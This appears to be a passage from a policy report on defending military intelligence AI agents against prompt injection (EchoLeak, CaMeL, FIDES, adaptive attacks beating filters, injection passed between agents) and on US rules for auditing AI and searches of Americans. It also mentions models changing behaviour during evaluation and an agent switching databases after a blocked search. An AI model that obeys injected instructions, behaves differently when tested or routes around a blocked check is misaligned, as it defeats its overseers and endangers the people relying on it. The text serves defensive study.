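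Language models have no firm boundary between data and instructions. SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases, with attackers typing database commands into web forms. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model, however, receives everything as one sequence and predicts what comes next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) describes training and filtering as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". The centre has also warned that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The NCSC recommends treating prompt injection as a confused-deputy problem,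 because the model is "inherently confusable".

The danger depends on what else the agent can do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that opens signals reports, reads social media and writes to the allied battalion has all three. A classified network with no internet connection makes it harder for stolen text to reach the enemy, but it does not stop the agent from sending an intercept to an ally. Sabotage requires only the untrusted content, because an injected instruction could make the agent leave out the imagery report.

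A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files, involved all three ingredients. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how an outsider's email to an employee could later cause Copilot to disclose data the employee was allowed to read. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual, without clicking on anything. Microsoft had a filter for prompt injections and controls on outgoing links, but the attack got past them.

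### Training and filters

Developers train models to ignore instructions in the documents they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition to test this training, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also concealed it from the user.

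The competitors saw the conversation before they attacked and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. An enemy usually would not have these advantages, but can try many times. If each planted post had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, 200 posts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

Newer models are better at resisting instructions hidden in data. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using an extension of AgentDojo. That benchmark gives agents 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging programs and hides hostile instructions in the data. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark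 and does not prove immunity to an attacker who adapts.

Filters, which screen a document before the agent reads it, are affected even more when attackers adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against a fixed attack and against attacks that software revised according to which attempts succeeded. A filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini but let through 28 per cent of the adaptive ones. With PIGuard or a similar filter, agents also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless text that the agents needed.

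That loss could be worse in intelligence work, where the most valuable text is often an instruction. A filter that removes commands might delete an intercepted order telling a battery to move by dawn.

Vague requests make attacks easier. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 54 per cent of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, compared with 17 per cent when the request specified the action and all its details. An officer should therefore name the recipients of a summary instead of asking the agent to send it to whoever the documents suggest.

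Training and filters are worth having because they stop many attacks with little effort, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend both. But they offer no guarantee, and the agencies acknowledge in their guidance that input controls only "partially mitigate" the common risks. The other defences are designed to limit what can happen when injected instructions do reach a model.

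### A reader that cannot act

In 2023 Willison proposed dividing an agent between two models. A privileged model receives the officer's request and operates the tools, but never receives the collected documents. A quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools. After it summarises the social-media post, the software stores the summary under a name, such as "post summary". The privileged model can use that name to have the software put the summary into a report, without receiving the text itself. The five countries' guidance recommends a similar separation between "Reader" and "Actuator" roles.

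An instruction in the post can then distort the quarantined model's answer, but it cannot make that model open a file or send a message. This holds only if the software never shows the answer to the privileged model. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by researchers at Microsoft, measured what happens when a design relaxes that condition. In AgentDojo, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o completed an average of 84 per cent of tasks across the four groups when nobody attacked it, but 152 attacks against it succeeded. An agent that kept all untrusted text hidden and had no quarantined reader stopped every attack but completed only 47 per cent of tasks. Adding a reader and letting the planning model decide when to open hidden text raised this to 61 per cent, but 21 attacks succeeded.

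A compromise is to give the privileged model only answers from a fixed list, such as "yes" or "no" to whether a post mentions a missile launcher. A one-bit answer is too short to contain an instruction, although the post's author still influences which answer the model receives.

### A plan fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, takes the division further. For the daily summary of the battery it would work like this:

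1. A planning model reads the officer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that searches the four collections, extracts any sightings of the battery, drafts a summary and sends it to the brigade's list.
2. Separate software runs the program and stores each result where the planning model cannot see it.
3. When a step requires understanding a text, the software passes the text to a quarantined model.
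4. The software records which sources each result depends on, and checks this record against a security policy before every tool call.

CaMeL guarantees that no document can add a step to the plan, but a document can still influence which planned steps the software carries out. If the plan includes warning the helicopter unit whenever an item places launchers near the crossing, a false post could trigger that warning but could not add a message to anyone else.

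The guarantee assumes that the officer's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy and that the software tracks every dependency. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL doesn't track every dependency. It can miss a secret that affects a value only because the program skipped a step, the same kind of leak that Denning described in 1976. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and each retry can reveal a little more about why the previous attempt failed.

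A fixed plan is also not enough by itself. Garby and colleagues sorted 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan. In the other 47, the attack could succeed by misusing a planned step, such as by changing the details of a payment. Blocking these attacks requires the policy checks. With the checks on, CaMeL stopped every attack in their tests but completed only 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with the checks off.

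Other tests also found that CaMeL is secure but reduces an agent's usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The developers of a rival system ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to their set-up, so the results may understate what it can do. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of their ten defences, but it reduced usefulness the most on four of five models.

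CaMeL lowers task completion less with better models. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policy checks lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. An ordinary agent that finds launchers beside a river crossing can then search for reports on the crossing, but CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for it. In some of the maintenance tasks, a sub-agent that could not find data for the requested machine or date returned data for a similar one, and the plan continued anyway. A summary could present yesterday's imagery as today's in the same way, even without an attacker. CaMeL is therefore better suited to a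 routine daily summary than to an open-ended investigation.

### Several protected agents can still be vulnerable

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several, each with its own CaMeL protection, and found that an attack could still succeed. The first agent correctly treated a database's contents as untrusted, but then included them in its request to a second agent that sends messages. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it trusted the attacker's text as an instruction.

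This happened rarely in their tests, in at most 0.5 per cent of attacks on any model. But they prove that the weakness exists in almost any hierarchy of such agents that reads untrusted data, so an attacker who knows about it could look for it. They address it by sending instructions and data through separate channels and having the software reject any instruction that contains collected material. No attack succeeded after this change, but the completion rate on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points on average.

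Military systems that pass work between agents, such as the one the DIA is building, will need a rule like this at every handover. Agents from different countries would have to follow the same rule, because one agent that mixes the two channels can mislead the next.

### Biba's model: secrecy rules in reverse

The labels in the previous section control where secrets go. Similar labels can control what untrusted material may influence. In the mid-1970s Kenneth Biba, who worked at MITRE like Bell and LaPadula, reversed their rules to protect the integrity of data:

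| | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| A program may not read | Anything above its clearance | Anything less trusted than itself |
| A program may not write to | Anything less secret than what it has read | Anything more trusted than itself |
| When a summary combines two items | Only people allowed to read both may read it | Anyone who could write either may have influenced it |

Adding a source to a summary can shrink the list of people permitted to read it, but never the list of people who could have written part of its content. If *W₁* and *W₂* are the sets of people who could have written two items, the set of possible writers for a summary of both is *W₁* ∪ *W₂*. Once a summary draws on a public post, anyone may have influenced it.

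The strict ban on reading less trusted data would make intelligence work impossible, because the agent has to read what the enemy wrote. A looser version of Biba's model lets the program read such data but then lowers the program's trust level.

FIDES, the design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applies this looser version to language models. It gives every piece of data a secrecy label and a trust label. Untrusted results stay hidden from the planning model, as in CaMeL, but the model can choose its next step after each result instead of fixing the whole plan in advance. It may also open a hidden text, in which case every decision it makes from then on counts as untrusted. Before a tool runs, ordinary software can apply two rules:

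- An action with real consequences requires a trusted decision.
- Information may go only to people who are allowed to read it.

If the labels and rules are correct, untrusted text cannot trigger a forbidden action, whatever the model outputs. The guarantee also assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. It does not protect against an intruder who alters a database that the software labels as trusted, or an observer who infers information from the order of the agent's actions.

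With its rules switched on, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo that the researchers counted as real. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives these completion rates for GPT-4o when nobody attacked:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
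| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Under the same rules, FIDES's completion rate falls less than an ordinary agent's, except on travel tasks, where the rules rarely block anything and GPT-4o often misused the hidden values. With o1, which reasons at greater length, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the FIDES rules in separate software and also found that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeeded.

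### Asking a person less often

In these completion rates, every blocked action counts as a failure, but a real agent could ask a person to approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured how many tasks an agent can complete without asking for approval in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the model, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks unaided. FIDES completed 50 per cent, because it had to ask only when an action broke a rule. Prudentia, a new version of FIDES that tells the planning model the rules in advance, completed 59 per cent.

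Fewer requests should also mean people read each one more carefully. Prudentia lets a user vouch for a whole document, so a trusted list of ten errands needs one approval instead of ten. But this makes each approval more dangerous, because if an officer vouches for a planted document, the agent will treat any instruction in it as the officer's own. Military software should limit this option to documents whose origin it can verify, for example with a signature.

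Garby and colleagues built an agent that uses a similar mechanism, backed by computer-checked proofs about how labels spread. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its checks on, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. The proofs cover the software that runs the agent, so they hold even if the language model misbehaves, provided people have labelled the sources correctly.

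### The post may inform the summary but not choose its readers

FIDES can apply different rules to different parts of the same message. This is what the officer's summary needs, because it should draw on the social-media post without letting the post's author decide anything else:

| Part of the message | Where it comes from | Must it be trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to send | The officer's standing order | Yes |
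| The recipients | The officer's distribution list | Yes |
| The text | The four items, including the post | No, but every recipient must be allowed to read it |

Suppose the post contains an instruction to add another recipient. The quarantined model might copy that recipient's address into its answer, and a strange sentence might appear in the summary. But the address would still be labeled untrusted, so the software would not use it as a recipient. If the planning model opened the post and decided to send a second message, that decision would also be untrusted, and the software would block the message.

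The trust label should stay attached to the text after the agent sends it. Readers of the summary and the next agent that retrieves it both need to see which sentences rest on a public post. Software can also enforce the ban on agents editing authoritative records by applying Biba's rule against writing to more trusted data.

The headquarters can limit the damage further by giving the quarantined model one document at a time. An instruction in the post could then corrupt the notes on the post, but not the notes on the imagery report. The notes could also have fixed fields for the type of equipment, the place and the time, which would leave little room for a hidden instruction to reach the model that writes the summary. But details without a field, such as the nets over the launchers, would be lost.

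### False statements still get through

A document can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. If the caption falsely says that someone photographed the launcher at the quarry this morning, the plan and the recipients stay the same and no rule blocks the message. The defence has worked as designed, but the summary may still lead to helicopters flying over the orchard. Protecting against planted falsehoods requires checking sources against one another.

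Injected instructions can also succeed by changing only the text an agent writes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* acknowledges that an email could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The paper's count of zero successful attacks excludes cases that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking secrets. That is reasonable for an office assistant, whose worst mistakes are usually actions such as payments. In intelligence, however, the text is the product, and a commander may act on it. The count is therefore little evidence that an enemy could not distort a report.

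Tasks that require the agent to follow a document are another limit. Both successful attacks on the agent that Garby and colleagues built involved a task in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. No label could distinguish the false payment from the real one, because the user had asked the agent to trust the file. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same case and excluded it from what their system is meant to prevent. A military equivalent would be an agent that carries out any collection request in an ally's messages. The agent should accept such a request only if a signature shows that the ally sent it, and even then the request should not give the agent any access that the ally lacks.

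A headquarters that tests these defences should therefore check the agent's summaries as well as its actions. Staff could plant a practice post that falsely places the battery at the quarry, run the agent with and without it, and compare what the helicopter crews would read about the orchard in each summary.

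## Which rules apply, and who answers for a mistake?

The rules on whether anyone has to run such tests were still changing in late 2026. In the United States, Directive 505 requires intelligence agencies to audit their AI and makes their staff responsible for how they use it. But President Trump has withdrawn the documents that supply the directive's risk rules, and the government does not appear to have published replacements.

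### Directive 505 and the law behind it

Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, signed the directive on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. Its authority comes from the National Security Act of 1947, a 2022 intelligence law and Executive Order 12333, the standing presidential order on intelligence work.

The 2022 law protects the core of Directive 505, because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* reproduces the current text. ODNI could rewrite the directive, but by law the director must still maintain AI policies for the agencies and review them every year. The policies must include minimum guidelines for monitoring and auditing models, testing them against attacks and enforcing performance targets in suppliers' contracts.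 In December 2025 Congress also called for testing standards proportionate to risk and told every agency head to track how well AI performs.

The directive itself imposes these duties:

- Each agency must audit its AI periodically, and its staff must be able to verify the results.
- Each agency must enter its AI models in a central registry, once the chief AI officer for all the agencies has designated one.
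- An agency that waives a minimum risk practice must normally report the waiver to that officer within three days.
- Each agency needs a process for identifying who is accountable when AI output is wrong.
- Staff remain "responsible and accountable" for analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. They must be able to challenge its findings and reject them when appropriate.

ODNI sets no interval for the audits and lets each agency audit itself. The registry lists models, so a thousand agents built on one model could share a single entry. An investigator would need another register to find the agent that wrote the battery summary. The chief AI officer makes waivers available to ODNI's civil liberties officer, but the directive does not require either officer's approval for a waiver.

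The rest of the armed forces have less formal rules. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets of responsible AI in a memo, which does not have the force of a department instruction. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. The office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

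### The memorandum that removed the risk rules

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". President Biden issued the older memorandum in October 2024 with a detailed framework. According to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy organisation EPIC, the framework banned some uses of AI, named high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. Directive 505 relies on all three, because it tells ODNI to build them into the agencies' own risk framework.

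Directive 505 is probably not "associated guidance", because its authority comes from statutes and an older executive order. ODNI still listed it in July 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists showed no later version that month. NSPM-11 directs agencies to update their policies once new guidance appears, which suggests that existing policies stay in force until then.

The duties on audit, registration and human responsibility can therefore continue as before, but the risk rules are harder to interpret. One agency could argue that the old bans survive because ODNI adopted them as its own, while another could argue that they ended with the memorandum. ODNI does not appear to have settled this publicly.

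### The missing replacements

NSPM-11 ordered new documents within 90 or 120 days:

| Document | Due | Who prepares it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
| Classified annex | 3 September 2026 | Not specified |
| Strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices | 3 October 2026 | Director of national intelligence, defence secretary and NSA director |
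| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October 2026 | Defence secretary, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence |

None of them appeared to be public by early December. The annex is secret by design, and White House officials review the security practices and test methods before any publication. An agency may therefore be following rules that outsiders cannot read, or the rules may not exist yet.

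The governance policy is supposed to match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September gives some indication of what that could mean, because it covers the department's intelligence staff and uses the civilian definition of "high-impact" AI. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the department now requires human oversight only for high-impact uses, where AI output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects. A daily summary might fall outside that definition if the commander reads it alongside other reports, even though a false sentence in it could get people killed.

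The department's chief AI officer may also waive any requirement, including a ban, if the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* that the officer can grant these waivers without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. Directive 505 allows waivers only for minimum risk practices.

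Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is responsible for revising Directive 505. He also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). ODNI had been working on a policy framework to speed up AI adoption since at least March (Defense One, *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption*, 2026). Congress may add its own requirements. A bill the House intelligence committee passed in July would establish a chief AI officer for the agencies and give their inspector general new powers (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026).

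### An order to hurry and advice to wait

A month before Trump issued NSPM-11, the NSA co-wrote the five countries' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The memorandum tells the NSA to help put the most advanced models into use across national security work "without delay".

The joint guidance and the memorandum differ more in their aims than in what they legally require. The guidance is advisory. The memorandum is an order, but it sets no deadline for agents to take over any particular task. It also requires testing and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct. A headquarters that kept agents away from Secret reports until the new test methods arrived could plausibly claim to respect both documents, though its commander might still feel pressure to allow access sooner.

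The argument for speed is that delay does harm. The White House argues that competitors are deploying military AI with little regard for oversight, and that earlier bureaucracy kept good tools from American forces. A correct warning about the orchard is useless if it arrives after the helicopters have taken off. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, promises to "take smart risks" and correct course, as Collins reports. That approach suits mistakes that staff notice quickly and can reverse, but a leaked intercept is neither quickly noticed nor reversible.

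One reason for caution is that little about AI agents can yet be verified. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that standards are immature, that controls designed for people do not always work on agents, and that models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. One component's error can also spread to every agent that relies on it. The directorate and its partners recommend asking whether a repetitive task is worth doing at all before automating it.

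The tests of citations and leaks give more reason for caution about letting an agent send reports than about letting it draft them. An agent that writes for one cleared officer, shows its sources and cannot send anything can still mislead that officer, but the officer has a chance to catch the error. If it writes directly to allies, it can mislead them and expose an intercept at once. Starting with the drafting agent would still go beyond the five countries' advice, because the reports are sensitive, but that exception would be easier to defend than one for an agent that sends reports.

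Critics of NSPM-11 disagree about how much it changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that it shifted the priority from governance to adoption. EPIC complains that the memorandum invokes civil liberties without telling agencies how to protect them. EPIC also objects to a passage about the privacy of "American citizens", since legal protections extend to many non-citizens. The wording could mislead staff about whose privacy they must protect, although it cannot remove non-citizens' rights, because agencies must carry out the memorandum consistently with the law.

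*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by two former officials at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is more favourable. Michael Horowitz finds more continuity than change, especially on human accountability, but doubts whether people will trust this administration to apply it. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, approves of combining fast adoption with in-house testing and wants Congress to write the safeguards into law. EPIC and Horowitz can both be right, because the principle that people answer for AI has survived without the public procedures for applying it.

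### Searching for people

An agent studying an air-defence battery may end up studying people. Suppose the photograph of the launcher came from an American journalist's account. To judge whether the photograph is genuine, the agent might search every collection for the journalist, and rules about Americans would then apply.

Executive Order 12333 governs much of American intelligence work abroad. It allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and some organisations) only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Directive 505 calls for extra guidance on using AI with such data. It gives the attorney general's procedures priority over that guidance if they conflict, so an AI policy cannot authorise a search that the procedures forbid.

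Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Americans' messages to those foreigners enter the same databases, where staff may search for them. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. A court authorises it for a year at a time, and that authorisation remains valid after the statute lapses (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

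The current Section 702 orders run until 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In April the House passed a renewal that would require FBI lawyers to approve searches for Americans and ODNI to review all of those searches each month. In June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up. In late November, lawmakers were still arguing over whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

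Foreigners have fewer protections, but people in states that qualify under a 2022 order can ask a public authority in their own country to forward a complaint about American signals intelligence to ODNI.

### Does an agent's search count as a query?

Since 2024, the law has required a sign-off, a written justification and a record when the FBI searches Section 702 data for information about an American. A dispute about filters comes closest to showing how those rules would apply to an AI agent. Analysts would run a broad search and then use a menu to show only messages involving one participant, without recording that second step as a search.

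In March 2026 the surveillance court found that filtering results to show one American's messages amounted to a search of that person. The ruling is secret, so this account relies on press reports summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The government was reportedly appealing, and by 27 October it was 44 days past the legal deadline for publishing the ruling or a summary. According to Reason's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), using the filter now counts as several separate queries.

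If the reports are accurate, an agent that retrieves one American's messages is probably making a query even though nobody typed the name. The effect on that American is the same, and otherwise an agency could avoid the rules by having software do the search. An appeals court's 2019 ruling in a criminal case supports this view. The court held that searching the collected data is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. A lower court then found that warrantless searches in that case had violated the amendment, according to Common Dreams' *Boosting Reform Calls, Judge Finds FISA Section 702 Backdoor Searches Unconstitutional*.

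A reasonable objection is that "query" would lose its meaning if it covered every automatic step, since computers already index and translate every message in a database. A workable test is whether the software singles out a person, which indexing does not do but an agent does when it gathers everything the journalist wrote.

Language models make that distinction hard to enforce. An agent could open 500 messages about missile launchers, read them all and report only what the journalist said. Because it never searched for a name or applied a filter, a log of search terms would not show that it had singled out the journalist. Software could reduce the problem by replacing Americans' names with neutral labels before the model reads the messages. The agent would then have to request a person's identity, and that request would leave a record.

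A person should justify the query, because only a person can be held accountable for the reason. The agent may draft the justification, but the officer who assigned the task should approve it before the search runs. "The agent considered it relevant" would not be enough. An officer who approves a plan for the whole task should name any Americans the plan covers.

This arrangement may not work if agents make too many searches. The FBI made about 7,400 searches for Americans in 2025, down from 57,000 in 2023. Agents making 250 such searches a day would make about 91,000 a year, or 12 times the FBI's total. At ten minutes per search, reviewing them would take about eight full-time lawyers. A large agency could afford that, but the agents would have to pause during each review.

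### Data that agencies buy

Agencies can also buy information about people, including phone location data, from commercial data brokers. They need no warrant for this, as Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains. ODNI last amended the intelligence agencies' policy on sensitive commercial data in February 2025. AI Analytics' *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* lists the policy's main requirements as assessment, approval, safeguards and reporting, but does not show whether every agency follows them.

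Agents make purchased data more revealing. An agent might need minutes to match one phone's movements with social-media posts and property records, which would take a person days. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes a November letter to Congress in which more than two dozen advocacy groups made this argument. The groups want warrants for Section 702 searches and an end to data purchases that bypass warrants.

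When rules differ by collection, an agent may also turn to whichever collection is easiest to search. If the software blocks a search for the journalist in intercepted messages, the agent may try the bought location data instead. An agency can prevent this by applying the check to the person as well as the database, so that a refused search triggers a review before the agent looks for the journalist elsewhere.

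### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 is stricter than Section 702 in one respect. Staff need a warrant issued by a minister and approved by a judicial commissioner to examine the content of messages intercepted in bulk if they are looking for someone known to be in the British Islands. But the Act defines examination as a person reading, looking at or listening to material, so it is arguable whether this requirement covers messages that only an AI agent has read.

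NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, including accountability and traceability. They commit the allies politically but contain nothing as specific as Directive 505's three-day limit for reporting waivers. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

An American headquarters and an allied battalion may therefore use the same agent's output under different laws. They can agree in advance on whose rules apply to a search and who must report an error. Without an agreement, each side may assume that the other has checked the output.

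### Who answers for the sentence about the quarry?

Suppose the bad summary goes out. An allied helicopter crew reads that the battery remains at the quarry, flies over the orchard and comes under fire. Several parties helped to cause this:

| Party | What it controlled | When it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | Approval of the summary | The officer could have seen the entry's date in the time available but did not look |
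| Commander | Pace, staffing and the agent's freedom to send | The commander demanded more summaries than the staff could check |
| Agency or headquarters | Data, testing and permissions | Nobody owned the quarry entry, or nobody tested the agent on old records |
| Vendor | The model and its software | The product missed an agreed standard, or the company hid a known fault |

Directive 505 places the first responsibility on staff, but it also says they must be able to review and reject what the AI produces. Staff can be held responsible only if they have that ability. An officer who had two minutes and no link to the database entry could not have checked the summary before approving it, so blaming that officer would not fix the cause of the mistake.

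The Pentagon has a clearer rule for software. Under guidance that took effect in September, developers remain fully accountable for code that AI writes and must treat it as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must approve changes that affect safety or security. Headquarters could adopt the same principle for reports, but officers would have to check doubtful sentences against the evidence because they can't run them on test cases as programmers can with code.

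NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads accountable "at every level of command", but only for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. That passage does not mention false reports. Horowitz reads the memorandum more broadly, as making commanders responsible for the appropriate use of AI, and ordinary command responsibility supports that view. Commanders also decide how many summaries each officer handles. If a commander approves automatic release to save time, he or she is partly responsible for the resulting errors, even if someone else's name is on the report.

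Agencies are hard to hold accountable from outside. Directive 505 lets each agency design its own process for handling wrong output, and NSPM-11 creates no right enforceable in court. If an agency skipped a test, the injured crew could not sue over it under the memorandum.

Vendors answer for mistakes mainly through their contracts. The 2022 law directs ODNI to specify how agencies should set performance targets for vendors and enforce them. A contract for the battery agent could set a maximum rate of unsupported statements and require the vendor to report faults it discovers elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* (2026) predicts that NSPM-11's principles will also become contract requirements.

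The memorandum also shifts some responsibility from vendors to the government. Vendors must not be able to disable a system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a vendor from switching off an agent during a battle, but a vendor who finds a dangerous fault may have to wait for approval before repairing it. If officials delay the approval, they should answer for errors the repair would have prevented.

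When many contributors are involved, each can blame another. After the Minab strike, officials criticised staff for trusting Maven, while Palantir said it was not responsible for the data. Responsibility was easier to assign after the Belgrade bombing. Investigators could tell who had located the target and who had reviewed it, so the CIA dismissed one officer and disciplined six others. A headquarters can keep mistakes traceable by naming in advance an owner for each record, an owner for each agent and an approver for each report.

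### Is a log of sources accountability?

A sceptic could object that all this record-keeping produces evidence without holding anyone accountable. The log might show that the officer approved the summary at 07:12 without opening any of its sources, but this has no consequences unless somebody reads the log, has the authority to demand an explanation and can act on the answer.

According to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a post on the opinion blog Locke Step, an official swears to the facts when the FBI applies for a wiretap, but a search of the Section 702 database leaves only a log entry, with no sworn statement. The post cites the wiretap applications for Carter Page, an adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. An inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, and an FBI lawyer who had altered an email pleaded guilty.

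But accountability also fails without a log. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that agencies kept filter searches out of audits and annual counts by not recording them as queries. If so, the FBI's reported compliance rate of 98.5 per cent covers only the searches it recorded. Recording searches may also deter people from making them. The staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, attribute part of the fall in FBI searches to tighter rules, but worry that agents now also avoid some proper searches.

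A log is therefore necessary, but the objection is right that it is not enough, and the people to review it are usually missing. The Justice Department's inspector general found in October 2025 that the FBI's auditing office was understaffed and that the bureau was folding it into another division. If an agency buys thousands of AI agents but leaves its audit posts empty, nobody will read the logs, however good they are.

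Two additions would make the battery agent's log more useful. Approval could require a short statement in the officer's own words, such as "I opened the database entry, and it is nine days old." An officer can be asked to explain a false statement, whereas a click proves little. Reviewers from outside the chain of command could also recheck a random 5 per cent of approved summaries against their sources. If an officer let 100 faulty summaries through, there would be an over 99 per cent chance that the sample included at least one. Even if the reviewers noticed only half the faults they saw, they would have about a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one.

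The allied helicopter crew's own investigators still could not read the log needed to explain the mistake, because it also contains the American intercept. They would have little reason to trust a summary from the headquarters under investigation. The allies could agree in advance to let a few officers from each country inspect such logs together and report the cause without the secret details.
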